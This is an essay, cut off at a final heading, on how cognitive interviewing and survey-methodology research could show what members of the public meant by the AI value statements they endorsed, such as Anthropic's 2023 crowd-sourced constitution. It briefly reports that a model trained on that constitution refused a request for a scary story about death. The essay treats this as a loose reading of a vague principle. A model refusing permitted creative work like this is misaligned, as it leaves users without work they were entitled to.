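# Cognitive interviewing as a test of what people meant by the AI value statements they endorsed

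## What does an endorsed value statement leave unsaid?

Survey researchers use cognitive interviewing to find out how people understand a question before putting it to thousands of others. An interviewer asks a few participants to think aloud as they answer, then asks what they took particular words to mean.

The method bears on AI because some developers now ask the public how AI systems should behave. These consultations produce value statements, which are short sentences such as "AI should be respectful" that participants endorse or reject. If enough people endorse one, the developer may adopt it as a principle in a document that guides a model's training or evaluation. A principle is usually too vague to check a response against, so someone turns it into draft criteria, which are rules that a response either meets or fails. A set of criteria is called a rubric, and the person or model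 that applies it is the grader. OpenAI has tried having members of the public write the criteria.

A person who agrees that an AI should be respectful has some idea, perhaps a hazy one, of what that requires, allows and forbids. The vote does not record this reading of the statement. Whoever writes the criterion also has a reading, and the rubric is based on that one. The two readings may match, but usually nobody has checked.

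### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write that the result was, as far as they know, the first language model trained on principles that came from the public. The experiment is old for the field, but it is still a good case to study because the team published nearly every step, including the ones they had doubts about.

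They used Constitutional AI, a training method guided by a written list of principles called the constitution. For each prompt in a database, a grader model selects whichever of two possible responses better fits a given principle. Developers normally write the constitution, but here the public was to supply it.

The 1,002 participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform where people mark short statements "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training could not meet, which left 275 statements. They reworded statements instead of deleting them where they could, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

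To choose among the 275, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts voters into opinion groups by how they vote, and the score for a statement *s* multiplies together the estimated probability of agreement in each group *g*:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*)

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then took public statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas as well. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each of the two groups agrees with it (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). The researchers did not base the cut-off on a theory of how much agreement is enough.

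Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the blog post that preceded the paper, explains why the team then edited the public's statements. Anthropic's own constitution had 58 principles, and the team did not know how training would go with a much longer and more repetitive one. They also worried that an idea would gain weight merely because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. So three researchers independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. They then rewrote each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that", which Anthropic concedes involved "some subjective mapping". The team had considered a template that quoted each public statement unaltered and asked for the response most consistent with it, but rejected it because it departed from a style they knew to work. The finished constitution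 had 75 principles.

Neither the paper nor the post reports that participants checked the new wording. The only safeguards were internal. Three researchers settled the wording by consensus and made as few changes as possible. This protects against one researcher's quirks but not against a reading that all three share, and three people working on the same project probably share a few. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (December 2023), which has the same title as the post, nonetheless presents the outcome as a "publicly-designed" constitution. That is a fair description of where the ideas came from, but a stretch for the wording.

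### A principle about balance, and a criterion for it

Number 23 on the list in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* starts with the words "Choose the response that most provides" and continues: "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation." (The list itself has "provies", a typo; the spelling is right further down the same document.)

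Huang and colleagues show that three public statements went into it. One participant wanted the AI to be able to give "objective information expressing all sides to a question or political disagreement". Another wanted it always to provide "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum". The third statement reads "So should always present all side of a situation."

Merging these statements was reasonable because they look like the same idea, but it changed their meaning considerably. Somebody who agreed with the line about the political spectrum endorsed a rule about politics, while the principle covers every situation, including vaccines and disputes with landlords. "Both sides" became "all sides". The statement that the AI should *be able* to give all sides, which a system could satisfy by doing so when a user asks, became a requirement to do so in every response.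 Then the training template replaced "always" with "most", so the grader picks the more balanced of two responses even if both are badly slanted. Nobody voted on the combined sentence, and the average participant cast fewer than 40 votes, so many of the people who endorsed one of the three statements probably never saw the other two.

Suppose a developer wants to check responses for balance and drafts a fairly ordinary criterion from the principle: "The response presents at least two opposing positions and gives them equal space." A grader can apply it by counting positions and comparing paragraph lengths, and two graders would seldom disagree.

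It also settles several questions that nobody asked the endorsers. Does balance apply to every topic, or only where informed people disagree? Is a "side" anything that somebody believes, or does it need evidence? Does equal treatment mean equal length? What if a user preparing for a debate wants the best case for only one side? May the AI say which position has the stronger evidence after presenting both?

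One endorser may have had cable news in mind and wanted a chatbot that doesn't favour a party. Another may have wanted plain facts without spin, and would find a list of arguments for each side irritating. A third may have hoped to hear minority views that are usually left out, and would find two positions too few. All three press "Agree". When people interpret the same words differently like this, it is called interpretive divergence.

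Two of the co-authors wrote prompts to bring out differences between the model trained on the public constitution and one trained on Anthropic's. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public-constitution model said it was not and described the evidence, while the other model declined to take a view. Huang and colleagues consider the first response consistent with the public's emphasis on objectivity. But it fails the draft criterion because it gives all its space to one position. It would pass if it gave half its space to the hoax theory. It seems unlikely that many endorsers wanted that, but this is a guess, and the votes cannot show whether it is right.

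The same model was also more inclined to decline questions about political opinions. The paper reconciles the two behaviors by suggesting that objectivity means siding with the science where there is science and staying out of matters of opinion. That reading is sensible, but nobody has shown that the public shares it.

A cruder case concerns principle 52, "Choose the response that is least scary." When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public-constitution model refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Huang and colleagues point to the principle in their notes on the pair. This is a single hand-picked exchange, and with 75 principles, we can't be sure which one produced the refusal. Still, someone who agrees that an AI should not be scary might well mean only that it should not menace people. The wording leaves open whether ghost stories count.

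### Four levels between a concept and a score

Social scientists have long had to measure things such as democracy or ideology, where people dispute the very meaning of the term. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the evaluation of generative AI is a problem of the same type, and they adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It separates four levels, which look like this for balance:

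1. The *background concept* is the whole spread of meanings that people attach to a term. For balance it takes in fairness between parties, absence of spin, room for minority views, proportion to the evidence, and no doubt more.
2. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that somebody selects from that spread and ties to things an observer could see. One candidate: on questions where informed people disagree, a balanced response describes each widely held position in terms that its supporters would accept.
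3. The *measurement instruments* are the tools and procedures that yield scores, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules. The draft criterion belongs here, together with whatever instructions the grader receives.
4. The *measurements* are the scores, for instance the share of a model's responses that pass.

Systematization is getting from the background concept to a definition. Operationalization is building instruments from that definition, and application is using them on a set of responses. Interrogation is checking whether the instruments and scores are valid.

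Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as an example. They first choose which groups to consider, then look to psychology and linguistics for observable signs, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They define the amount of demeaning text in a response as the sum of the counts of each sign. Only after settling this definition do they decide who should do the counting and with what guidelines.

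The developer with the balance criterion went directly from a loose idea of balance to a rule about positions and space, without first specifying what balance meant. Wallach and colleagues find this jump common in machine learning. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, offer only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding. They could disagree, for example, about whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. A grader model given only the word "balanced" is in much the same position.

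Skipping the definition also shuts people without technical training out of the argument over meaning. A member of the public can argue about whether balance should extend to settled facts, but will struggle to object to a scoring rule in an evaluation pipeline, even though the rule determines the answer. Letting such people take part is one of the main reasons Wallach and colleagues give for keeping the stages apart.

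The jump most threatens content validity, the degree to which a measure covers everything important in the concept it is meant to capture and nothing outside it. Wallach and colleagues divide content validity into three facets: contestedness (whether people dispute what the concept means), substantive validity (whether the measure picks up the right observable things, and only those) and structural validity (whether the parts combine into a score in the right way).

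The balance criterion could lose content validity in every one of these ways. It leaves out accuracy and tone, so a response that gives two positions a paragraph each but describes one of them contemptuously would pass. It adds a requirement of equal length, which none of the three original statements contains. Its parts combine badly, because a careful survey of four positions fails as completely as propaganda if one of its paragraphs is short. People who want balance in politics may also contest whether it should apply to the moon landing.

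An expert panel could fix some of this by writing a better definition, but even one that satisfied every scholar of journalism could miss what the voters had in mind. A publicly sourced principle gets its authority from the people who endorsed it, so their background concept matters most.

### Why votes and consistency checks miss the problem

High agreement with a value statement is evidence that people approve of the sentence, but not that they understand it the same way. Survey researchers commonly divide answering into four stages (understanding the question, recalling what bears on it, forming a judgement and giving a response), and a vote records only the last. With a thousand more participants, the developer would have a more precise estimate of how many people approve, but would learn nothing new about what they took the sentence to require.

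Vagueness may even help a statement win approval. The public constitution has principles favouring the response with "the most good qualities", the one that is "most acceptable" and the one that is "most worthwhile". Voters can interpret such phrases however they like. By contrast, Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that failed for lack of consensus between the groups, and both forced a choice. One put the common good above individual preferences, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. This pattern is only suggestive, because fairly specific principles also passed, including one on accessibility for people with disabilities. But Huang and colleagues take the low polarisation in the votes as a sign of common ground, and some of that agreement may be on words that nobody had to define. They acknowledge in their limitations that people may agree on a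 principle and disagree on how to implement it, and that they could have shown participants examples of model behaviour.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses checking whether each person answers consistently in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate or compare a model's responses and the model learns from their judgements. The paper argues that the field has put great effort into combining ratings but little into asking whether the ratings express preferences at all. It describes four checks: whether a person rates the same item alike on different occasions, rates equivalent wordings alike, gives the same answer when the order of presentation changes, and holds a consistent position across related items.

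None of these checks detects interpretive divergence, where raters understand the same criterion differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. A rater who always takes it to mean informative will pass every check, giving the same scores next month, under a different wording, and in a different order. Those scores express a real preference, but about something other than what the developer meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on why raters disagree. A developer might personalise the model if the raters' values differ, but should fix the criterion if they understood it differently.

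Their experiments concern inconsistency, which is a separate failing. In PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot conversations, the researchers took pairs of closely similar items that the same person had rated and found a gap of at least 15 points on the 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs, about 20%. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 240 of 673, about 36%. This second figure needs some care because it rests on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. The three pairs they judged equivalent in meaning are a better test of inconsistency, and 16.7% of those ratings differed by more than 30 points.

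When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a good reason to worry about noisy ratings, but it doesn't show how many raters understood "harmful" in the intended sense. Removing inconsistent raters would still keep a rater who consistently applied an unintended reading.

Ghafouri and colleagues name three other tools for interpretive divergence: differential item functioning analysis, factor analysis across populations, and cognitive interviews. The first tests whether people who are alike on the thing measured but belong to different groups respond differently to an item. The second tests whether items relate to one another in the same way in each group. Both are statistical methods that need several items on the same concept and information about who answered, and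 a vote on a single value statement supplies little of either. Even with the right data, they can show that a group responds unusually to an item, but not what its members thought it meant. An interviewer can ask someone who agreed with the balance statement whether they wanted the hoax theory to get half the answer.

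## Why do people read the same sentence differently, and how did survey researchers find out?

For decades, survey researchers tested a questionnaire by having interviewers give it to between a dozen and fifty people, as they would in the real survey, and then report which questions had caused trouble. *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questionnaires* (Presser, Rothgeb and colleagues, 2004) explains that this method can miss misunderstandings, because a person can misread a multiple-choice question and pick an answer without giving any sign of it, perhaps without realising it themselves. Interviewers can notice a refusal or a long silence, but they can't tell a confident misreading from a confident correct reading.

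Consultations about AI can miss the same problem. Anthropic's moderators could catch a garbled statement, but a fluent one would have looked fine to them even if people understood it in four different ways.

### Belson's second interview

In the mid-1960s William Belson tried a more direct approach in London. He took seven questions that people had answered in an ordinary interview and sent a different interviewer to see those people the next day. The second interviewer reminded each person of the question and their answer, then asked, "exactly what did you think the question meant?" After some neutral follow-ups, the person worked out the answer again, this time aloud. The interviewer then asked prepared questions, different for each of the seven, to test a particular suspicion Belson had about each one.

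At the end, the interviewer read out the original question again and asked how the person would answer it now. Anyone who gave a new answer had to explain why. This step helps separate misreadings that affect the answer from those that don't.

Six interviewers trained for two weeks and recorded 265 of these interviews, and four analysts coded the problems they heard on the tapes. Belson published his account in 1981 as *The Design and Understanding of Survey Questions*, but it had little effect on how others tested their questionnaires. Presser and colleagues suspect that the amount of work put people off.

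They also see a weakness in Belson's design, which assumed that people could reconstruct what they had been thinking a day earlier. Later research gives reason to doubt this, and interviewers now usually ask a question and discuss its meaning in the same session. People who endorsed an AI principle may be interviewed months after they voted, so it would be safer to show them the statement again and ask what they take it to mean now.

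### What counts as smoking a cigarette?

Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad later measured the problem in papers from 2000 and 2005 about how people understand questions on smoking. *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (Conrad and Schober, 2005) describes the second study. In a laboratory, 125 New Yorkers answered by telephone questions from the tobacco supplement to the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey. They then completed a multiple-choice questionnaire about how they had interpreted the words, and answered the original questions again with the official definitions printed alongside. This let the researchers see whether each person's reading differed from the official one and whether the difference changed the answer.

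People interpreted even the seemingly clear question "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" differently. Some counted cigars, pipes or marijuana, and some left out cigarettes that they had only taken a puff from or had not bought themselves. These differences put 10% of respondents in the wrong group, smoker or non-smoker, for the rest of the survey. The 2003 version of the supplement's script, *February 2003, June 2003 and November 2003 Tobacco Use Special Cessation Supplement* (2006), includes a note for the interviewer that 100 cigarettes is about five packs, so the designers apparently expected people to have trouble with the number. Suessbrick and her colleagues instead found that people had trouble with the words "smoked" and "cigarettes".

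Across the questionnaire, respondents' interpretations differed from the official definition on at least one feature 59% of the time. In 45% of those cases, they changed their answer after seeing the definition. Multiplying the two rates suggests that respondents changed roughly 27% of all answers after seeing a definition that differed from their own interpretation.

Some of those changes probably had nothing to do with definitions, because people give different answers on different occasions anyway. Another study by Conrad and Schober, a telephone survey of 227 people about housing and purchases, gives an idea of how often this happens. When a second interviewer asked the same questions a week later with no clarification, 11% of answers changed. When the interviewer could explain the terms, 22% changed.

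A later paper on the smoking questions, *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* (Schober and colleagues, 2018), covers 131 interviews and reports that 12% of people changed their answer to the question about 100 cigarettes after seeing a standard definition. This is close to the earlier 10% but is not really independent confirmation, because the two studies share a design and a research group and may share some interviews.

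The same paper stresses that many misreadings are harmless. Someone who wrongly thinks that pipes count in a question about smoking, but has never smoked one, still gives the right answer. Misreadings are more likely to matter for an AI principle, because it applies to whatever millions of users type, whereas a survey answer depends on one person's life, which contains only a few borderline cases. If two endorsers disagree about whether "balanced" covers medical advice, their disagreement will matter because some user will ask for it.

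Value statements are matters of opinion, unlike questions about smoking, which ask for facts. Conrad and Schober report that people vary at least as much in how they interpret the terms in attitude questions as in factual ones. They worry that attitude surveys may partly measure how people understood the words.

The 59% figure doesn't carry over directly to AI because it measures how often people departed from an official definition, and a publicly endorsed value statement has none. A developer needs to know how far the endorsers differ from one another and from the person drafting the criterion. The smoking studies make it likely that they differ a good deal, but don't show how much.

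### Readers fill in what a sentence leaves out

The psychology of reading offers an explanation. Roger Tourangeau reviewed the field for survey researchers in a paper in the *Background Papers* of Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues (1984). One of his examples is a passage from an experiment by the psychologists Bransford and Johnson. It tells the reader to arrange items into groups, says that one pile may be enough, and warns against doing too many things at once. Every sentence is easy, but the passage makes almost no sense until the reader learns that it is about doing laundry. Then it is clear, because the reader knows how laundry works and can supply what the text omits.

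Readers constantly fill in what a text leaves unsaid, usually without noticing. When Thoreau writes that he borrowed an axe and went down to the woods, we infer that he means to cut timber. If Raskolnikov, the murderer in *Crime and Punishment*, had borrowed the axe, we would infer something else. Tourangeau adds that people do not sharply distinguish what a text strictly implies from what is only probable. Readers therefore feel that the writer said what they themselves supplied.

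People with different backgrounds read different meanings into the same sentence. Tourangeau cites earlier work by Belson and a study by Fee for the finding that even an everyday phrase such as "energy crisis" had a wide range of meanings, and that different kinds of people favoured different ones. "Balanced information" is surely no clearer. A debate coach might think of two teams with equal speaking time, and a nurse of a leaflet that gives a drug's benefits along with its side effects. Both know what "balanced" means, but they have used the word in different settings.

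Context can narrow the ways people interpret a sentence. Tourangeau suggests, as rough guidelines, that longer questions, more explicit ones, and ones grouped with related questions should leave less room for mistaken inferences. A value statement on a voting platform gives readers very little of this help. It is one short sentence, written by a stranger, about any conversation anyone might have with an AI.

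The surrounding statements may also affect how people read a statement. In some surveys, people answer a general question about their happiness differently right after answering one about their marriage. One interpretation is that they take the general question to cover everything except the marriage, since they have already dealt with that. Participants in the Anthropic consultation each voted on only a fraction of the statements, so one person might have read a statement about balance right after several on political bias, and another after several on medical advice. This could easily have changed how they understood it, but nobody has checked.

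People often don't notice when a word is ambiguous, and Conrad and Schober argue that surveys give them little reason to. The words are ordinary, the researcher chose them, and if the respondent misunderstands them, that is the researcher's problem. To test this, they and their colleagues gave people floor plans on which a den was serving as a bedroom. Some participants only reported the number of bedrooms in a web survey. Others needed the number to look up the rent in a table, so a mistake would lead them to the wrong price. Both groups could click on "bedroom" for a definition. In the ambiguous cases, those looking up the rent clicked 47.7% of the time, and those answering the survey 23.4%. A person voting on how an AI should behave is in the same position as the survey group, but has no definition to click on.

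### Four stages between a sentence and a vote

Tourangeau divided answering a question into comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response, so understanding the words is only the first of four stages. His division became the standard model behind cognitive interviewing. His example is a question about whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. They may think "two weeks" means this calendar week and the last one. They may forget a visit, or merge two similar visits into one. They may misjudge how long ago a visit was. Or they may remember everything correctly but keep quiet out of embarrassment.

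The model also works for opinions, with some adjustment. Suppose a school librarian is voting on one of the public's statements from the 2023 consultation, that the AI should always provide "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum".

During comprehension, she has to decide what the sentence covers. She takes "both sides" to mean the two main parties and assumes the rule applies when a user raises a political topic. Someone else might think it also applies to climate questions, because the parties disagree about climate. The sentence allows both readings, so neither person is being careless.

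Retrieval is different for opinions because there is no fact to look up. A respondent has to draw on beliefs, feelings and examples, and the examples that come to mind may not be typical. If a chatbot gave her a one-sided summary of a ballot measure last week, she is judging the statement as a rule for ballot measures. Had she recently seen a chatbot treat a quack cure as one respectable option among several, she might feel quite differently about the same words.

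At the judgment stage, she must turn all this into a single view. She wants balance on tax policy but not on Holocaust denial, which some people on the fringe of the political spectrum promote. She may decide that such cases are rare and that she is broadly in favour, or she may never think of the exceptions. Willis (1999), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, a training guide for interviewers, includes motivation at this stage, meaning whether a person puts in enough effort to answer thoughtfully. He also includes the wish to look good, which could affect her answer because few people want to be on record against balance.

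Response means fitting that view to the buttons on the voting platform, and there is no button for "yes, unless one side is making things up." She could submit her own statement saying so, but pressing "Agree" is much easier. Her exception would have been the most useful thing she could tell the person drafting the criterion, but it is lost at this point even if she thought about it carefully.

These stages matter because a problem at each one needs a different remedy. If she understood "both sides" in a way the drafter never considered, the criterion may be wrong. If she understood it as the drafter did but pressed "Agree" because disagreeing felt rude, rewriting the criterion will not help, because she never really endorsed the principle. A good interview should be able to distinguish these two cases.

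Tourangeau did not claim that everyone goes through the stages in order. People sometimes choose an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking. The model works better as a list of places to look for problems than as a description of how someone thinks.

### How thinking aloud met the follow-up question

Tourangeau wrote his paper for an early 1980s seminar for psychologists and survey researchers, part of a project on the Cognitive Aspects of Survey Methodology. According to Presser and colleagues' history, cognitive interviewing began to spread from this seminar. Afterwards, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus analysed how people answer survey questions about past events, using a technique that Herbert Simon and his colleagues had developed to study problem solving. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and researchers studied the transcript, called a verbal protocol.

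K. Anders Ericsson and Simon had set out a theory of when such protocols can be trusted. Roughly, people must report what is in their short-term memory at the time, and speaking must not alter their thinking. Working out how many times you saw a doctor last year is a bit like solving a puzzle, so the technique carried over fairly naturally to survey questions.

The other source was older and less theoretical. Survey researchers had long asked occasional follow-up questions, now called verbal probes, about what a respondent thought a word meant. Hadley Cantril and a colleague were asking one or two scripted probes by 1944, and Belson took the practice much further. According to Willis, probing had become increasingly popular among cognitive interviewers by 1999, although many combined the two techniques in a single session.

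For value statements, probing is probably more important than thinking aloud. People tend to understand an ordinary word like "balanced" at once, so they may have little to narrate. According to Presser and colleagues' summary of a later chapter by Willis, thinking aloud may fail to reveal how people interpret words, and targeted probes should do better.

Government funding made cognitive interviewing routine. The US National Science Foundation funded research on the technique, and in 1985 the National Center for Health Statistics opened the first "cognitive laboratory" for testing questionnaires with it. Other agencies and survey organisations soon followed. The government also exempted these tests from some of its clearance rules for surveys, and testing increased sharply during the 1990s. Practitioners agreed that the interviews were valuable but disagreed about how best to conduct them.

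### Whose meaning is the right one?

In most of these laboratories, the agency knew what it wanted to measure and needed a question that people would understand in that way. Willis calls this approach reparative, and distinguishes it from a descriptive approach, in which the researcher documents how people interpret a question without trying to change it. *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) explains the distinction and gives a good example of the reparative approach.

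Researchers wanted to measure serendipity in recommender systems, such as the feeds on Instagram or Spotify. They defined it as a chance encounter with content that is both refreshing and enriching. Between May 2025 and May 2026 they interviewed 27 people in three rounds of nine, watching them browse a familiar platform and then asking how they understood each item on the questionnaire. After each round the researchers rewrote the items but kept the definition the same, and they continued until people read the items as intended.

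Researchers have revised smoking surveys in this way too. Westat (2010), a research company, tested questions for the tobacco supplement and found that people with more than one period of heavier smoking struggled with a question about when they "smoked the most". It recommended which of several alternative questions to use. The 2000 questionnaire *Smoking and Tobacco Use*, part of a US health survey, includes the question about 100 cigarettes without an explanation. In a later version, CDC's *Smoking and Tobacco Use*, the interviewer also gives the respondent a card showing which products to include and which to leave out.

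When a survey term has a set definition, explaining it to people can make their answers much more accurate. In a laboratory experiment that Conrad and Schober describe, people answered questions about fictional situations with known right answers. In one situation, they saw a receipt for a floor lamp and had to say whether the household had bought furniture. In ambiguous cases like this, people were right 28% of the time when interviewers could only read from the script, and 87% of the time when interviewers could explain terms in their own words without waiting to be asked.

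The librarian's answer can't be scored this way, because she can't be wrong about what she meant by "both sides" in the way that a person can be wrong about what a survey counts as furniture. The principle's authority comes from people like her, so if her reading and the draft criterion disagree, the criterion is more likely to be wrong. If an interviewer explains that "balanced" means equal space for each position and then asks whether she still agrees, she will give her opinion of equal space. That may be worth having, but it is a response to a new statement and is weak evidence about the old one. Even in ordinary opinion surveys, Conrad and Schober are unsure whether anyone can clarify a term without biasing the attitudes that people report.

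So publicly endorsed statements mainly need descriptive interviews, which record people's readings without trying to change them. A developer eventually has to settle on a definition to train a model, and somebody will have to choose between readings when they conflict. But the developer can do the descriptive work first and write the definition afterwards. Binst and Smets did something similar. They based their definition of serendipity on earlier interviews with users about when they had experienced it, and only then started repairing questions to match.

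Reparative interviewing is still useful later, with the graders who score responses. Once a developer has a definition of balance that it can defend as the public's, it needs graders to read the criterion in exactly that way. If a grader thinks "position" includes any view held by anyone, the developer can reasonably rewrite the criterion until the grader no longer thinks so.

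## How do thinking aloud and follow-up questions bring out what a person meant?

Principle 23, which is about balance, is written as an instruction to a grader. To interview people about it, a developer has to turn it back into a statement they can vote on: "The AI should give balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation." Anyone who took part in the 2023 consultation should first see the statement they originally voted on, because the merged version is new to them.

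### One session from start to finish

Willis advises interviewers to begin by explaining that they are testing the question, not the person, and to add something like "I didn't write these questions, so don't worry about hurting my feelings". This helps because people find it awkward to criticise a sentence in front of its likely author. The statement has to be true, so someone other than the person who drafted the criterion should do the interviewing, and the drafter can listen to the recording later.

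The interviewer then runs a warm-up, because few people have narrated their own thoughts before. Willis suggests asking participants to picture their home, count the windows, and say what they are seeing and thinking as they count. Someone who only says "eleven" hasn't understood the task yet, so the interviewer asks them to count again, room by room. A second practice round on an opinion would probably help here, since counting windows is poor preparation for talking about fairness.

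The interviewer then shows the sentence with the same three buttons that Polis uses, and asks the participant to say whatever comes to mind while reading and voting. If the participant falls silent, the interviewer says only "tell me what you're thinking". The participant has to vote before any discussion, because they can't recover their first reading after ten minutes of questions about the word "balanced".

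After the vote, the interviewer uses verbal probes, starting with the most open ones. Many sessions would then turn to vignettes, which are short concrete cases. At the end, the interviewer shows the sentence again and asks for a second vote, as Belson did in London. If the participant moves from "Agree" to "Pass / Unsure", the interviewer asks what changed.

The interviewer has to resist helping throughout the interview. Willis warns that people who have worked on ordinary surveys find this hard, because they have learned to reword a bad question until the respondent can answer it. A cognitive interview is meant to reveal where the wording confuses people, so when a participant asks "Balanced how?", the interviewer should ask what the participant would take it to mean and record that the participant asked.

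Willis says these interviews can be held in any quiet room, with a recorder if the participant consents. He considers about an hour the best length, but estimates that each interview takes at least three hours of work including preparation and writing up. He recommends that nobody do more than three in a day.

### Thinking aloud needs something to work out

Willis gives an example of thinking aloud at its best. An interviewer asks how many times a person has talked to a doctor in the past 12 months. The participant mentions a neighbour who is a doctor, a yearly check-up, a knee specialist, visits to the children's pediatrician and a chiropractor, and ends by saying they don't know what number to give because they don't know what the interviewer wants. The designers learn from this one answer, without any probing, that "talked" and "doctor" are both unclear.

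The participant said all that because they had to count visits and decide about each one. The balance statement gives people nothing to count, so they may just say "Yes, I agree with that" and press the button.

Garas, Blair and Conrad (2003) explain that in the original form of thinking aloud, the researcher gives the initial instructions, reminds people to keep talking and does little else, so the researcher should have little influence on what they say. If a participant volunteers that "balance" means no loaded words, the interviewer didn't suggest it. A few such remarks are useful enough to justify keeping the think-aloud step, even if most participants say very little.

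Thinking aloud has other drawbacks besides silence. Willis notes that some participants wander off the subject, and that thinking aloud makes people think harder than they would if they only had to say "I agree". *Pretesting* (Caspar, Peytcheva and colleagues, 2016) describes research with Chinese respondents that found limits to transferring the technique between languages and cultures. SSRS, an American survey company, says in its account of a webinar it gave in January 2025 that researchers use thinking aloud less often than probing.

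It would be good to have an experiment that randomly assigned people to one technique or the other, but the best-known comparison, by Theresa DeMaio and Ashley Landreth of the US Census Bureau, had a different design. According to Presser and colleagues' summary of DeMaio and Landreth's 2004 chapter, three organisations tested the same questionnaire, each with two interviewers who conducted five interviews apiece. Each organisation used its usual methods, reported the problems it found and rewrote the questionnaire to fix them. Three experts separately reviewed the original, and a fourth organisation then tested the original and all three revisions in new interviews.

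The organisations agreed only modestly on what was wrong, and each tended to report problems the others had not. The findings of the interviews and the expert reviews matched much better on which questions were faulty than on what the fault was. No organisation's revision was consistently better or worse than the rest.

This comparison can't show whether thinking aloud or probing works better, because the organisations also differed in who did the interviewing, where they did it, and whether they reviewed the tapes. It does suggest that two competent teams could interview people about the word "balanced", agree that it causes trouble, and explain the trouble differently, so a developer that hires one team may get only one of those explanations.

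Reviewing the interview tapes may have mattered more than the interviewing technique. One organisation worked only from notes and memory, and it found the fewest problems and agreed least with the experts. DeMaio and Landreth suspect this was because it didn't review the tapes.

### Asking straight away or waiting

An interviewer can probe right after each answer (concurrent probing) or after the participant has finished the whole questionnaire (retrospective probing). Participants can also think aloud either while they answer or just afterwards.

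Asking follow-up questions straight after each statement catches participants' thoughts while they are fresh. But by the fourth statement, they expect a question about every word and start scrutinising the wording. SSRS warns that this approach, called concurrent probing, can condition people to overthink. Saving the questions for later lets participants vote at a natural pace, but Willis sees a serious danger that they will have forgotten what they were thinking and will make up an explanation without realising it.

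Willis and SSRS recommend concurrent probing early in development, when the wording is still unsettled, and retrospective probing later, when researchers want to test the questionnaire as it will run in the field. SSRS also combines the two.

Value statements make a compromise fairly easy, because voting on one takes seconds. The participant could vote on five or six statements without interruption, ending with the one about balance, and the interviewer could then start by probing that one. The vote would resemble a real one, and the participant would have cast it less than a minute earlier. Probes about the earlier statements would be less reliable, so the interviewer should vary the order between participants if those statements matter too.

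### Scripted probes and improvised ones

The interviewer can write probes in advance for words that the researchers already suspect, or think them up on the spot when the respondent hesitates or looks puzzled. QRCA Views (2026), a magazine for qualitative researchers, describes current practice in much the same terms as Willis did in 1999.

With a script, everyone hears the same question about "all sides", so the developer can compare the answers, and a less experienced interviewer has set questions to rely on. But a script covers only the misreadings that the team has already thought of. Willis argues that the most productive probes often come up during the conversation, and he compares the interviewer to a clinical psychologist, who prepares some questions and chooses the rest in response to the patient.

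*Which probes are most useful when undertaking cognitive interviews?* (Priede, Jokinen and colleagues, 2014) measures how useful different kinds of probe are. Camilla Priede and one of her co-authors, Stephen Farrall, had compared probing with thinking aloud in a 2011 paper. The 21 survey questions tested in the 2014 study are closer to value statements than most questions tested in cognitive interviews, because they were largely about attitudes, including how fair people thought the criminal justice system was.

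Three interviewers held 49 interviews in England and Finland and delivered 2,955 probes, about 60 per interview. The researchers divided them up more finely than Willis does:

- Anticipated probes were in the script for everyone (1,561 of them).
- Conditional probes were also in the script, but the interviewer used them only if the participant gave a certain answer or behaved in a certain way (237).
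- Emergent probes were improvised responses to something that had come up in the interview (1,004).
- Spontaneous probes were improvised too, but followed only a hunch that something was wrong (10).

The remaining 143 were remarks such as "I see" that keep a person talking. The researchers rated each reply by how much it revealed about how the participant had understood the question or reached an answer. They rated 3% very useful, 71% useful, and 21% not very useful.

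Conditional probes drew the most useful answers. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and interviewers, the odds of a less useful answer were about 55% lower for a conditional probe than for an anticipated one. Emergent probes did about as well as anticipated ones. Spontaneous probes did worse, but there were only ten of them, too few to conclude much.

The researchers rated the usefulness themselves and did not assign probes to questions at random. Conditional probes also have an advantage, since the interviewer uses them only when there is already a sign of something to find. Still, the result suggests including conditional probes in the script. For the balance statement, one could be, "If the participant mentions politics, ask whether they had anything else in mind as well." This keeps the interviews somewhat comparable while letting the interviewer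 follow up on what the person said.

One interviewer also drew more useful answers than the other two, and the researchers could not explain why, since all three probed in much the same way. Relying on a single interviewer for a whole project would therefore be unwise.

### Six probes for the balance statement

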